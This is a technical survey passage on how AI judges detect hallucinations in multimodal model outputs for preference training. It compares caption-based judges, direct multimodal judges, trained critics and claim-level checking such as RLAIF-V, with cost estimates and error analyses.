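### What the judging costs

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of generating the scores at less than $20, at $1.50 per million tokens. This seems too low, because $20 would buy only about 13.3 million tokens, or 111 for each of the 120,000 judgments. That is less than the length of a caption alone, which is roughly 140 tokens according to a footnote in the NAACL version.

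The published instructions to the judge add about 165 words, or perhaps 220 tokens. Each request also includes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ChatGPT writes an explanation. If each judgment takes roughly 500 tokens, the total is 60 million tokens, or $90. Scoring all six answers in one request would cost closer to $20, but the published prompt has space for only one answer.

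Neither figure includes the cost of the captions. In *VideoJudge*, a paper on training judges for video, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the total should include the cost of writing descriptions. Zhang and colleagues put a typical video at 2,048 tokens and the price of GPT-4V at $30 per million tokens. At those rates, captions for the videos behind the 20,000 preference questions would cost up to about $1,300. Captions for all 900,000 videos would cost nearly $60,000, although the team also used them to pre-train the model.

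Captions still save money. If GPT-4V judged all 120,000 answers directly, the frames alone would cost over $7,000 at the same rates. With captions, GPT-4V processes each video once, and ChatGPT can reuse the caption for every answer. Counting only the captions needed for the preference questions, the method costs around 8 cents per pair, compared with 30 cents per human comparison for LLaVA-RLHF. These are rough estimates based on 2024 prices.

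### What captions omit or get wrong

For the NAACL version, human annotators checked 75 captions, 25 from each source. They found 21 incorrect items in 14 captions and 12 missing items in eight. Zhang and colleagues report 81% accuracy and 89% coverage, the shares of captions in which annotators found no incorrect items and no missing items, respectively. Because the sample is small, the true share of captions with an incorrect item could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 29%.

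The annotators may also have missed errors. One caption describes a truck's engine sound "becoming increasingly prominent", but GPT-4V received only still frames and could not have heard an engine. The annotators marked the truck's direction of travel as an error in this caption, but not the sound. Newer captioners make mistakes too, as *DetailVerifyBench* showed for Gemini 3 Pro.

Captions can miss events even when the sampled frames show them, because GPT-4V has to detect what changes from one frame to the next. Its caption for a field hockey match gave the score as 0–2 but left out the change to 1–2. Waheed and colleagues found that their video judge, which receives frames directly, became more accurate as they raised the maximum number of frames from 30 to about 120. Ten frames therefore probably omit useful evidence, at least for longer videos.

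ChatGPT writes the questions from the caption, so the caption nearly always contains the answer. But a response may also include details that the caption omits, such as the piece of eggshell, and the judge's instructions have no rule for these. If ChatGPT treats them as false, it penalises true observations, and the model learns to mention only what a caption would usually include. If ChatGPT ignores them, the model can invent details, such as a cat on the kitchen counter, without losing points.

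GPT-4V's hallucinations can make a false answer look true. The annotators found that it had read "Jimmy's BBQ" on a shirt as "Johnny's BBQ" and mistaken a man's blue trousers for a blue stool or ladder. If ChatGPT writes a question about what the man is standing on, the reference answer will include the stool, and the judge will reward a model that repeats the error.

The harm from caption errors depends on how consistent they are. Misread names on shirts probably vary from video to video, so they mostly add noise. Consistent errors are worse because training can reinforce them. If a captioner often invents objects typical of the scene, the judge would reward the model being trained for inventing them too.

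The judge's instructions can allow for faulty captions. *SynPO* (2025) describes a method that also builds preference pairs for video models. A text-only judge compares a caption of the whole video with captions of its separate segments. Captioning segments separately should reduce missed events. The prompt states that the segment captions may be inaccurate and instructs the judge to tolerate minor deviations. This keeps the judge from penalizing some true statements because of a faulty caption, but can also let small hallucinations through.

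### Human-written descriptions of images

A judge for images can rely on descriptions that people have already written. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for HA-DPO (hallucination-aware DPO). The images come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described many separate regions of each picture. Each image has on average 21 labelled objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships between objects.

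The model first describes an image in detail. GPT-4, working only from text, then receives this description and all the Visual Genome annotations for the image. It marks each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, gives a reason, and rewrites the hallucinated ones. The corrected description becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one.

This resembles the human corrections in RLHF-V, but GPT-4's corrections differed in style from the original model's rejected responses, so DPO could learn the difference in style instead of the difference in accuracy. In early tests, the model eventually repeated the same word or sentence. GPT-4 therefore rewrote both the corrected and the rejected responses in its own style, three times each. With $\beta = 0.1$, this step raised the share of distinct four-word sequences in the trained model's descriptions from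 25.9% to 90.0%.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) criticises this solution because neither response is now in the style of the model being trained, which could make the training less effective on the model's own writing. Adding 6,000 examples closer to the model's style reduced hallucinations further, but it also more than doubled the amount of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

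### When missing means false

Zhao and colleagues give an example of a judge confusing an omission with a contradiction. The model describes a group of skiers and also mentions trees in the background, a blue sky and some clouds. GPT-4 marks these details as hallucinations because no region description mentions them. Its instructions allow the verdict "cannot judge", but suggest it only for subjective matters such as atmosphere. They also call the region descriptions the ground truth about the image.

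The details may be false, but GPT-4 has no evidence of that. People also often leave out background such as trees and sky when they describe a skiing photograph. The corrected description replaces the trees and sky with more statements about the skiers and their equipment. If the trees and sky are in the photograph, the resulting pair trains the model to stop mentioning visible things.

GPT-4 isn't consistent either. It accepts the model's first sentence, which mentions a snowy slope, because the annotations include a snowy hill. It then objects to a later sentence partly because no annotation describes the slope as covered in snow. In a second example, about a city street, it accepts a sentence about a woman in a white dress crossing the road. Its stated reason is that the annotations mention a woman walking, but that doesn't support the dress or the crossing.

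The team checked GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences describing 20 images to measure how often such errors occur. The verdicts were right 88.30% of the time when GPT-4 had only Visual Genome's annotations, and 95.84% of the time when people added more facts about each image.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The reported recall figures imply that GPT-4 wrongly rejected 12.3% of correct sentences with the original descriptions and 2.4% with the more complete ones. The share of hallucinations it missed fell only from 10.6% to 7.8%. The team added facts to the descriptions after noticing mistakes caused by incomplete annotations, so those facts may have suited these images unusually well.

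The paper used the extra facts in its test but not in its training data, so the training labels probably contain about as many errors as the less accurate set of verdicts.

The test that used the extra facts is the sentence-level hallucination ratio (SHR), the share of hallucinated sentences in descriptions of 200 images, as judged by GPT-4. HA-DPO lowered it only slightly. It also raised accuracy on the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects:

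| Model | SHR before | SHR after | POPE accuracy before | POPE accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.3% | 44.4% | 51.1% | 86.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 51.2% | 49.1% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.7% | 34.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |

MiniGPT-4's 35-point gain on POPE after HA-DPO training is less impressive than it looks, because the model started with an extreme bias towards answering yes. Before training, it said yes to 98.7% of the questions, half of which were about absent objects. After training, it said yes to 42.2%, but almost half of the sentences in its own descriptions still contained hallucinations.

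A third verdict for any missing detail would avoid some of these false alarms. *RefCaptioner* (2026) uses one to evaluate video captions. A text judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tries to answer a fixed set of questions from a caption and can mark a question as unanswerable. The caption's inaccuracy rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answerable questions, and its coverage is the share of all questions that are answerable. If a caption leaves 20 of 100 questions unanswerable and leads to eight wrong answers, its coverage is 80% and its inaccuracy rate is 10%.

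Developers could use these two rates to choose a captioner before building a judge on its captions. The judge may raise false alarms if coverage is low, and it may reward false answers if inaccuracy is high.

*Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024) uses GPT-3.5 to compare a video model's caption with a list of events taken from a labelled caption. GPT-3.5 counts events that the video model missed separately from events that it invented or described wrongly. The method still depends on the labelled caption, so a real event missing from the list may count as invented.

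### How much the description affects the judge

*Frames2LoRA* (2026) still uses caption-based judging for its main quality scores, even though its judge, Qwen3-VL, can process video. The judge receives the task, a reference text and the model's output, but no frames.

Waheed and colleagues compared text-only and video judges more directly. They had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large multimodal model, write detailed descriptions of videos. Text-only Qwen3 models judged responses using these descriptions, while Qwen2.5-VL models of various sizes used the video frames. The numbers in the model names give their size in billions of parameters. The first two result columns show the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the intended ratings. The last shows how reliably each judge rated a correct answer above a wrong one on LongVideoBench, a test with long videos.

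| Judge | Evidence | VideoJudgeLLaVA | VideoJudgeVCG | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | frames | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | description | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | frames | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | frames | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The team concludes that text-only judges perform worse and that video input is crucial, but the results for small models are more mixed. The 4B text judge beat the 3B video judge on all three tests, and the 8B text judge beat the 7B video judge on LongVideoBench. A small judge may do better with a large model's description than with frames it cannot interpret well.

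The 72B model itself did better than any of these text judges, which suggests that its descriptions leave out useful information. But the text judges were also much smaller, so they may have reasoned less well about the same evidence. Testing a text judge of similar size would help separate these explanations. The first two columns also don't measure agreement with people, because their ratings come from an automated process in which one model wrote responses of a chosen quality and another checked them.

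In *PhysVidBench* (2025), a caption-based judge agreed with people more closely than a model that was given the videos. The benchmark tests whether AI-generated videos obey everyday physics, using yes/no questions about what should happen in each one. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives eight captions per video, each with a different focus, and answers yes if any one of them contains enough evidence. Fifteen participants watched 120 videos and answered the same questions. Across the four video generators in the study, the judge's correlation with the participants' answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, compared with 0.21 to 0.47 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B working from the videos.

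The eight captions probably helped, since something missing from one may appear in another. In a manual check, they covered 98.5% of events. Replacing the captioner with either of two other models gave very similar scores. But the questions cover only particular expected events, and the judge doesn't have to assess a free-form answer that could mention anything. According to the paper, the judge also cannot recover information the captions omit, and captions are unsuitable for continuous motion such as flames or turbulent water.

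Even with a good caption, a text-only judge can apply an erratic standard. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) reports a small experiment on 40 claims about one animated film. A multimodal model captioned the relevant frames without access to the claims, and a small language model (3 billion parameters) judged whether each caption supported its claim. With strict instructions, the judge rejected all 40 claims, including one that mentioned a squirrel where the caption had "squirrel character", but it accepted all 40 when the instructions allowed paraphrases.

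Kumar then replaced this judge with an even smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It flagged 11 of the 14 claims written in response to questions with false premises, and none of the 19 claims about things that happen in the film. But another model had written all the claims from captions by the same captioner, so the true ones rarely went beyond what a caption would include. In seven of the 11 flagged cases, the caption failed to support the claim but didn't contradict it. A true claim about a detail missing from the caption would probably have been flagged too.

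## Multimodal judges that see the image or the frames

A direct multimodal judge receives the image or the video frames, so it can check details that a caption leaves out. It can also misread the image or frames. Some developers use a stronger commercial model as the judge, some use a copy of the model they are training, and others train a model specifically to judge.

### GPT-4V as a rater

*Silkie* (Li, Xie et al., 2023) used GPT-4V to rate responses from 12 multimodal models, including GPT-4V itself and two versions of LLaVA-RLHF. The 80,258 instructions came from nine existing datasets, which cover everyday photographs, documents, medical images and other material. Four of the models, picked at random for each instruction, gave one response each.

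GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction, the responses and written guidelines. It rated every response from 1 to 5 on three aspects and gave its reasons:

- Helpfulness: is the response relevant, and does it help the user understand the image?
- Visual faithfulness: does the response match the image, without unsupported statements?
- Ethical considerations: is the response free of offensive, biased or harmful content?

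The resulting dataset is called VLFeedback. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe a larger version in *VLFeedback*, with 82,400 instructions, 67,000 images and 399,400 preference pairs. This version adds prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers.

The team puts the cost of rating at $0.004 per instruction, because one request covers four responses and all three aspects. This seems too low. At $30 per million tokens, the GPT-4V price that Zhang and colleagues cite in LLaVA-Hound, $0.004 buys about 133 tokens, fewer than the faithfulness guidelines alone contain. If a request takes 2,000 tokens, it costs 6 cents, and the whole dataset costs about $4,900. That is still a little over a cent per pair, compared with 30 cents for a human comparison in LLaVA-RLHF.

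### How separate the faithfulness score is

The guidelines assign a faithfulness score of 1 to significantly inaccurate responses and 5 to highly faithful ones. The middle of the scale is vague. A response with "some inaccuracies or minor deviations" scores 2, and one that "may have subtle inaccuracies" scores 3. The guidelines also don't relate the number of errors to the length of the response. If a ten-sentence description of the park photograph includes one invented bicycle, it could reasonably score 2 or 3.

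GPT-4V rated faithfulness and helpfulness separately, but the two sets of scores have very similar distributions. Li and colleagues suspect that a response's apparent helpfulness influenced its faithfulness score. The averages are consistent with this, differing by at most 0.3 points for each of the 12 models. The scores should be somewhat similar anyway, because a response that misdescribes the picture isn't much help.

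The faithfulness score seems to add some information beyond the helpfulness score. Only the two LLaVA-RLHF models scored lower on faithfulness than on helpfulness. This fits Sun and colleagues' own results, in which training made responses more informative but hallucinated responses stayed about as common.

Turning the ratings into preference pairs dilutes most of this information, because the team averages the three scores and prefers the response with the higher average. Suppose one response to the park photograph scores 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another scores 3, 4 and 5. The first averages 4.33 and the second 4.00, so training favours the less faithful response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple averaging may not be the best choice. A developer who cares mainly about hallucination could build pairs from the faithfulness scores alone, since the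 dataset keeps the three scores separate.

Another concern is that GPT-4V rated its own responses. They averaged 4.59 for faithfulness, almost a point above those of the next best model. GPT-4V was much stronger than the other 11 models, so much of this lead is probably real, but the team acknowledges that GPT-4V may favour its own style and detailed responses.

The ratings contain useful information beyond which model wrote the response. Training Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, to always prefer GPT-4V's responses lowered its perception score on MME, a general test of multimodal models, from 1,439 to 1,210. The score fell partly because the model began to write detailed answers where the test required a fixed format. Training on the actual ratings raised the score from 1,439 to 1,540, although MME perception doesn't measure hallucination in long answers.

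### A video model that judges its own answers

Developers can avoid paying for a commercial judge by having the model compare its own answers. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, do this for a system called VLM-RLAIF:

1. A fine-tuned video model writes two responses to a question about a video.
2. The fine-tuned model then acts as the judge. It receives the video, the question, both responses, a written description of the video and instructions for comparing them. It chooses one response and explains why.
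3. The team trains a reward model on 40,000 of these choices and uses it to improve the video model with PPO.

Ahn and colleagues give the judge a written description of the video along with its frames, because the model's vision encoder, CLIP, processes still images and doesn't capture changes over time well. They divide each video into three clips, caption each clip and join the captions in order. If a man pours milk and then stirs it, the order can be clear from the captions even when it is unclear from the encoder's output.

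To test the effect of the description, the team trained the model with and without it. The table shows scores out of 5 on a benchmark of questions about videos.

| Training | Correctness | Detail | Context | Temporal understanding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.79 | 2.82 | 3.37 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| AI feedback, no description | 3.26 | 3.11 | 3.74 | 2.78 | 3.14 |
| AI feedback, one caption for the video | 3.44 | 3.20 | 3.89 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
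| AI feedback, captions of three clips | 3.63 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 3.32 |

The model made over half of its improvement in correctness without any description, so its judgments of its own answers were useful even with only the frames. The description added another 0.37 points. Replacing one caption with three helped temporal understanding most, which supports the team's explanation that the judge has trouble with the order of events.

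These scores measure the trained model, so they don't show how often the judge chose the more accurate response, or whether the description made its choices more accurate rather than just more consistent. In their LLaVA-Hound paper, Zhang and colleagues doubt that a fine-tuned model can reliably check its own answers against a video, and give this as one reason for using captions and ChatGPT instead.

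The main version of VLM-RLAIF trains a 7B video model with a 13B reward model, so some of the gain might come from the larger model's abilities. But with a 7B reward model, correctness still reached 3.47, well above the SFT score of 2.79.

### LLaVA-Critic

Most multimodal models learn to answer questions rather than grade answers. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *LLaVA-Critic* that the open model LLaVA-OneVision often gave different responses the same score or declared a tie. They fine-tuned it on 113,000 judging examples covering 46,000 images.

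In about 73,000 of these examples, the task is to score a single response. Most of the responses come from VLFeedback, and GPT-4o provided the scores and reasons. The scoring instructions come from seven benchmarks, including MMHal-Bench. Where a benchmark had used a text-only judge with a written description of the image, the team changed the instructions so that the judge relies on the image itself.

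The other 40,000 examples are comparisons of two responses. About 25,000 use GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback, including 5,000 ties, and the other 15,000 use human feedback from LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. For every comparison, GPT-4o received the verdict and then wrote the reasons for it. If the verdict was wrong, as in the LLaVA-RLHF example about the cat's paws, GPT-4o had to justify the wrong choice.

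LLaVA-Critic receives the image, the question, one or two responses, the evaluation criteria and sometimes a reference answer. It outputs a score or a preference, depending on the instructions, with reasons for its judgment.

One of the training examples shows how such a judge can notice an error without treating it as one. Two responses describe a small train, and both wrongly say it is travelling along a track. One says it has six cars and the other says four. The comparison correctly prefers the response with four cars but doesn't mention the error about movement. When GPT-4o scores that response on its own, it notes that the train is stationary, but lists this among details that could make the description more comprehensive, and gives the response 85 points. A model trained on this example may learn to treat a false statement as a missing detail.

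The main result is that LLaVA-Critic's scores resemble GPT-4o's. Across seven benchmarks, the average correlation rose with training from 0.36 to 0.73 for the 7B version and from 0.63 to 0.75 for the 72B version. The correlation measures how well the model imitates GPT-4o, including any mistakes GPT-4o makes about the images. Xiong and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Critic against human preferences, and the 72B version agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o did.

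The LLaVA-Critic team describes its model as a cost-free alternative to GPT-4o, which the team estimates would cost $690 for three rounds of preference training. But developers still pay for the computing. Each round samples five responses to each question and compares every pair in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons per question. With the 9,400 questions from LLaVA-RLHF, three rounds require 564,000 comparisons, so the saving is largest for developers who already have suitable hardware.

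### A reward model that writes a critique first

MM-RLHF (Zhang et al.) trained a 7B judge on human rankings instead of GPT-4o's. It used the annotators' written reasons to teach the judge to critique a response before scoring it.

The annotators' reasons were accurate but brief, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions not to add new claims. The model learns to write the expanded critiques in the same way that it would learn to write any other text. For the scores, it uses the Bradley–Terry loss with the critique as an extra input:

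$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the critiques of the preferred and rejected responses, and the other symbols are as before. The total loss is the sum of this term and the loss for writing critiques. During training, the scoring part receives the critiques based on human reasons, but in use it must use critiques that the model writes.

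The team tested several versions on 170 pairs held out from MM-RLHF. The last column is stricter because a question counts as correct only if the model correctly ranks every pair of responses to that question.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from brief human reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from expanded reasons | 85% | 67% |
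| Human critiques supplied during the test | 93% | 87% |

The critiques helped overall, and the expanded reasons helped more than the brief ones. GPT-4o ranked 74% of the pairs correctly, about the same as the version without critiques. But the reward model has an advantage, because the test questions come from the same collection and annotators as its training data. The test is also small, with about ten questions in each of five categories.

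The large improvement from human critiques suggests that the model's main weakness is identifying what is wrong with a response, rather than turning a good critique into a score. The improvement may overstate this weakness, because an annotator's critique can reveal which response they preferred.

A wrong critique can also make the scores less accurate. For questions with short answers, the version without critiques ranked 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for the final model. With human critiques, the figure was 100%. If the model misreads a number in a chart and includes it in its critique, the score may reflect that error. Averaging the scores from several critiques made the results worse because some critiques were inaccurate.

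On an outside benchmark, the final model scored 50.5 on hallucination, well above most open models but below GPT-4o's 67.6. Its advantage over GPT-4o on MM-RLHF questions therefore doesn't show that it detects hallucinations better in general.

### Learning to judge by reinforcement learning

LLaVA-Critic and the MM-RLHF reward model both learn by copying written critiques. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a model write its own reasoning and rewards it for reaching the right verdict. The resulting judge, MT-RL-Judge, starts from Qwen3-VL-30B, an open multimodal model, and learns through GRPO.

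It trains on six tasks with about 33,600 human-labelled examples in total. Two tasks ask whether an image matches a text prompt, one asks whether an image is safe, and three ask about the quality of generated images. The judge receives an image, instructions and, where relevant, the prompt. It outputs its reasoning and then a verdict, usually yes or no. The reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{format}},$$

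where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Nothing in this reward checks the reasoning itself. If the judge reaches the right verdict after describing an object that isn't there, it still gets the full reward.

Wu and colleagues report that MT-RL-Judge performs best overall, but their results show no clear advantage on the six training tasks. Its average F1 score is 79.7, compared with 79.9 for the same model after supervised fine-tuning on all six.

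The difference between MT-RL-Judge and the supervised version appears when the format changes from judging one image at a time, as in training, to choosing the better of two. On safety, MT-RL-Judge scored 82.2, the original model without any judge training scored 73.1, and the supervised version scored 49.4. On matching images to text, which is closer to checking for hallucination, the scores were much closer, at 60.6 for MT-RL-Judge, 59.4 for the original model and 55.8 for the supervised version.

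In all these tasks the model judges images, whereas a hallucination judge assesses text about an image. Matching a prompt to an image requires some of the same skills, but the results don't show that MT-RL-Judge could find one false detail in a long answer. They do suggest that supervised training can make a judge depend on the format of its training examples, which matters if developers later use it on other kinds of questions.

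### Direct and caption-based judging compared

#### Cost

Judging LLaVA-Hound's answers directly from the frames, one at a time, would have cost over $7,000. Rating several responses in one request, as VLFeedback does, would reduce this. If all six answers to each of the 20,000 questions were rated together, each question's frames would be sent only once, and the total would be about $1,200, close to the estimated cost of captioning the same videos.

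Captions still have an advantage if developers judge many rounds of responses, because developers can reuse the same captions, while a direct judge has to process the frames again in every round. Judging several responses together may also change the verdicts, since a weak response can look better next to three worse ones.

#### Access to detail

A judge that sees the image could have looked for the trees and the sky in the HA-DPO paper's skiing photograph. It can check the details mentioned in the response, whereas a captioner has to choose in advance which details to describe and may omit ones that matter.

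However, a direct judge is also limited by its input. In the omelette example, a direct judge with the same ten frames would have no more evidence of the eggshell than the caption provides. It might still recognise the chopsticks when a response mentions them, even if it called them a fork when writing a caption.

#### Shared errors

A judge with the same visual weakness as the model it scores will mark the same mistakes as correct. Suppose 70% of a video model's answers about the omelette contain "fork" and the other 30% contain "chopsticks", which is correct. If the judge uses the same encoder and scores "fork" higher in 70% of the pairs where the answers differ, most of these pairs will train the model to repeat the error. A judge that makes just as many mistakes elsewhere but recognises the chopsticks would train the model towards the right answer.

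Self-judging is therefore riskier than using a stronger model with a different encoder. It also can't help when the model never produces a correct answer. MM-RLHF reports that a 7B model sometimes gave the same wrong answer to a difficult multiple-choice question in all eight attempts, which would leave even a perfect judge with no better response to prefer.

Stronger judges such as GPT-4V also make mistakes. Li and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4V disagreed with people and found that it had sometimes misjudged the image or given contradictory reasons. LLaVA-Critic may inherit such errors because GPT-4V or GPT-4o supplied the verdicts for about 87% of its training examples.

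A judge that reads captions can be more reliable than one that sees the video directly, depending on which model wrote the captions. A different, stronger captioner may correct a mistake that a model judging its own output would miss, but captions don't help if the captioner makes the same mistake as the video model.

#### Tests on the same responses

Few experiments give both kinds of judge the same responses. Zhang and colleagues (for LLaVA-Hound) and Waheed and colleagues did, but neither group measured the judges' agreement with people, so their results don't show which kind people would agree with more often.

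In VLM-RLAIF, the judge always received the video, and adding captions improved the trained model on all five measures. This suggests that developers with the resources to provide both frames and a description should do so, at least when the judge has a weak video encoder. A stronger judge may gain less from the description, and a wrong caption could mislead it if it relies on the caption over the frames.

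## Splitting a response into claims and checking each one

A judge that scores a long response as a whole has to find the factual claims, check each one against the image and decide how much the errors matter, all in one step. *RLAIF-V* (Yu et al.) separates these tasks. The judge checks each claim separately by answering a yes/no question about the image, and the score is the number of claims that fail.

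### Why one score for a long answer is hard to get right

If a judge assesses each claim correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 28% chance of assessing every claim in a 12-claim response correctly. A single overall score also doesn't show which claims the judge got wrong or whether it checked them all.

Yu and colleagues argue that the other statements and the structure of a long response make its false parts harder to recognise. They consider this a particular problem for open models, which are weaker judges than commercial ones such as GPT-4V.

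A short scale also loses information. For comparison, the team had open models score whole responses for hallucination from 0 to 3. A response earns one point if every object it mentions is in the picture, one if all attributes and positions match, and one if all relations match. An answer about the park photograph loses the first point whether it invents only a bicycle or a bicycle, a cat and a boy. Two long answers, one with three errors and the other with ten, both score 0 if each contains at least one error of every kind.

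### How RLAIF-V scores a response

The method has five steps:

1. A language model receives the question and the response, and rewrites the facts in them as self-contained sentences. These are the atomic claims. Its instructions tell it to leave out opinions and subjective statements.
2. A language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
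3. An open multimodal model, the judge, receives the image and one of these questions. The team records the probability that it answers "yes" and the probability that it answers "no".
4. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
5. The response's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

For a response $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the score is

$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\right],$$

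where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the two probabilities and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When two responses to the same question have different scores, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.

In the park photograph, a woman sits on a bench and a brown dog lies on the ground at her feet. Two answers about it each split into six claims. Answer A reads, "A woman is sitting on a bench. A brown dog is lying on the ground, and a bicycle is leaning against the bench." Answer B reads, "A woman is sitting on a bench, and a white dog is lying on it too. A boy is throwing a ball." The probabilities in the table are invented.

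| Claim in answer A | Yes | No | Claim in answer B | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a woman. | 0.97 | 0.02 | There is a woman. | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| The woman is sitting on a bench. | 0.94 | 0.05 | The woman is sitting on a bench. | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| There is a dog. | 0.96 | 0.03 | There is a dog. | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| The dog is brown. | 0.88 | 0.10 | The dog is white. | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| The dog is lying on the ground. | 0.81 | 0.17 | The dog is lying on the bench. | 0.35 | 0.62 |
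| A bicycle is leaning against the bench. | 0.12 | 0.85 | A boy is throwing a ball. | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The judge rejects one claim in answer A and three in answer B, so A scores −1, B scores −3, and A becomes the preferred response. The two answers share their first three claims, so if the judge wrongly rejected one of these, both scores would drop by one and the order would stay the same.

The score does not reflect how confident the judge is. The judge rejects the claim about the dog's position with a probability of 0.62 and the claim about the boy with 0.95, but each rejection lowers the score by one point. DPO then uses only which of the two responses scored higher, so scores of −1 and −3 have the same effect on training as −1 and −2.

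### What counting rewards

Suppose one answer makes two true claims, and another makes nine true claims and one false one. The first scores 0 and the second scores −1, so training favours the shorter answer, although most users would probably find the longer one more useful. A response that makes no claims, such as "I can't tell", also scores 0, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each response by the share of its claims that the judge rejects. This doesn't change the order in the example, because 0% is still better than 10%. The two methods can rank answers differently only when both answers contain errors. If one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has 20 claims, two of them false, the short answer ranks higher by count and the long one by share. But a model can lower its share by adding obvious statements, such as "There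 is a sky". In the team's test, people agreed with 83.3% of the pairs based on shares and 96.7% of those based on counts.

The answer with nine true claims would rank higher only if the score gave credit for true claims. If each true claim added one point and each false one subtracted three, that answer would score 6 and the short answer 2. But this scoring would also reward padding, and someone would have to decide how many true claims make up for a false one.

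### How much splitting improves the labels

To test whether splitting helps, the team compared different sets of labels in two ways. People checked whether they agreed with the preference in a sample of pairs, and the team trained LLaVA 1.5, a 7B model, on each set. The last column gives the trained model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which was 53.6% before this training.

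| Labels | Human agreement | Descriptions with object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 34B open judge, claims checked separately | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 34B open judge, whole response scored | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 12B open judge, claims checked separately | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's VLFeedback labels | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Scoring whole responses with the 34B judge barely changed the hallucination rate, while checking claims separately cut it by more than half. The 12B judge also produced much better labels when checking separate claims than the 34B judge did when scoring whole responses.

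Yu and colleagues don't state how many pairs people checked, but the percentages suggest a small sample. Agreement on 29, 27, 25 and 20 of 30 pairs would give 96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7%. The VLFeedback figure of 92.3% doesn't fit a sample of 30, but would fit 24 out of 26. The paper also mentions 100 checked pairs, but those were used to test GPT-4 as a benchmark grader, not to check the training labels.

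If the sample was 30 pairs, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99% with splitting, and from 49% to 81% without it. The benefit of splitting is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between 96.7%, 92.3% and 90.0% could be. The team also counts ties as agreement, so the figures overstate how often people preferred the same response.

Agreement with people doesn't fully explain the training results. GPT-4V's labels matched people's about as often as the 12B judge's did, but training on GPT-4V's labels led to more hallucination. One possible reason is that VLFeedback averages ratings for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, so people can agree with a preference that has little to do with accuracy. Its responses also come from 12 models, while RLAIF-V samples them from the model it is training, so VLFeedback's pairs differ more in style.

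An earlier version of the paper also tests splitting with smaller judges. When LLaVA 1.5 7B judged its own responses, object hallucination fell to 48.4% with whole-response scoring and to 39.5% with splitting. The difference was much larger on AMBER's yes/no questions, where the model's accuracy fell from 73.5% before training to 54.5% with whole-response scoring but rose to 77.4% with splitting.

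These results suggest that a model can detect some of its own errors when it answers a separate question about each one. This is probably because the earlier text in a long description can mislead the model. For example, after a sentence about a park bench, the model may be more likely to mention a bicycle, even if none is present. When the judge answers "Is a bicycle leaning against the bench?", the rest of the description cannot influence its answer.

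The extra questions take computing time. In the earlier version, collecting the data for the 7B model, including writing and judging the responses, took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with six hours for training.

### Other methods that look for the false part

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used claim checking to measure hallucination rather than to train models. Before extracting claims, the method uses ChatGPT to label each part of a sentence as descriptive or analytical, and it extracts claims only from the descriptive parts. In "A brown dog is lying on the ground, which shows how much it trusts its owner", the second part is an interpretation that the image can't confirm or refute.

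ChatGPT then splits the descriptive parts into facts about objects, relations, colours, counts and other properties. A visual entailment model checks whether the image supports each fact. The main score is the share of facts that the image supports, so a response with nine of its ten facts supported scores 0.9.

Jing and colleagues also measured how reliable the individual steps are. ChatGPT distinguished descriptive from analytical parts of sentences with 90.7% accuracy on 1,382 examples, while an open 7B text model reached about 70%. The seven models they tested as fact checkers ranged from 67% accuracy for the original LLaVA to 85% for LLaVA 1.5.

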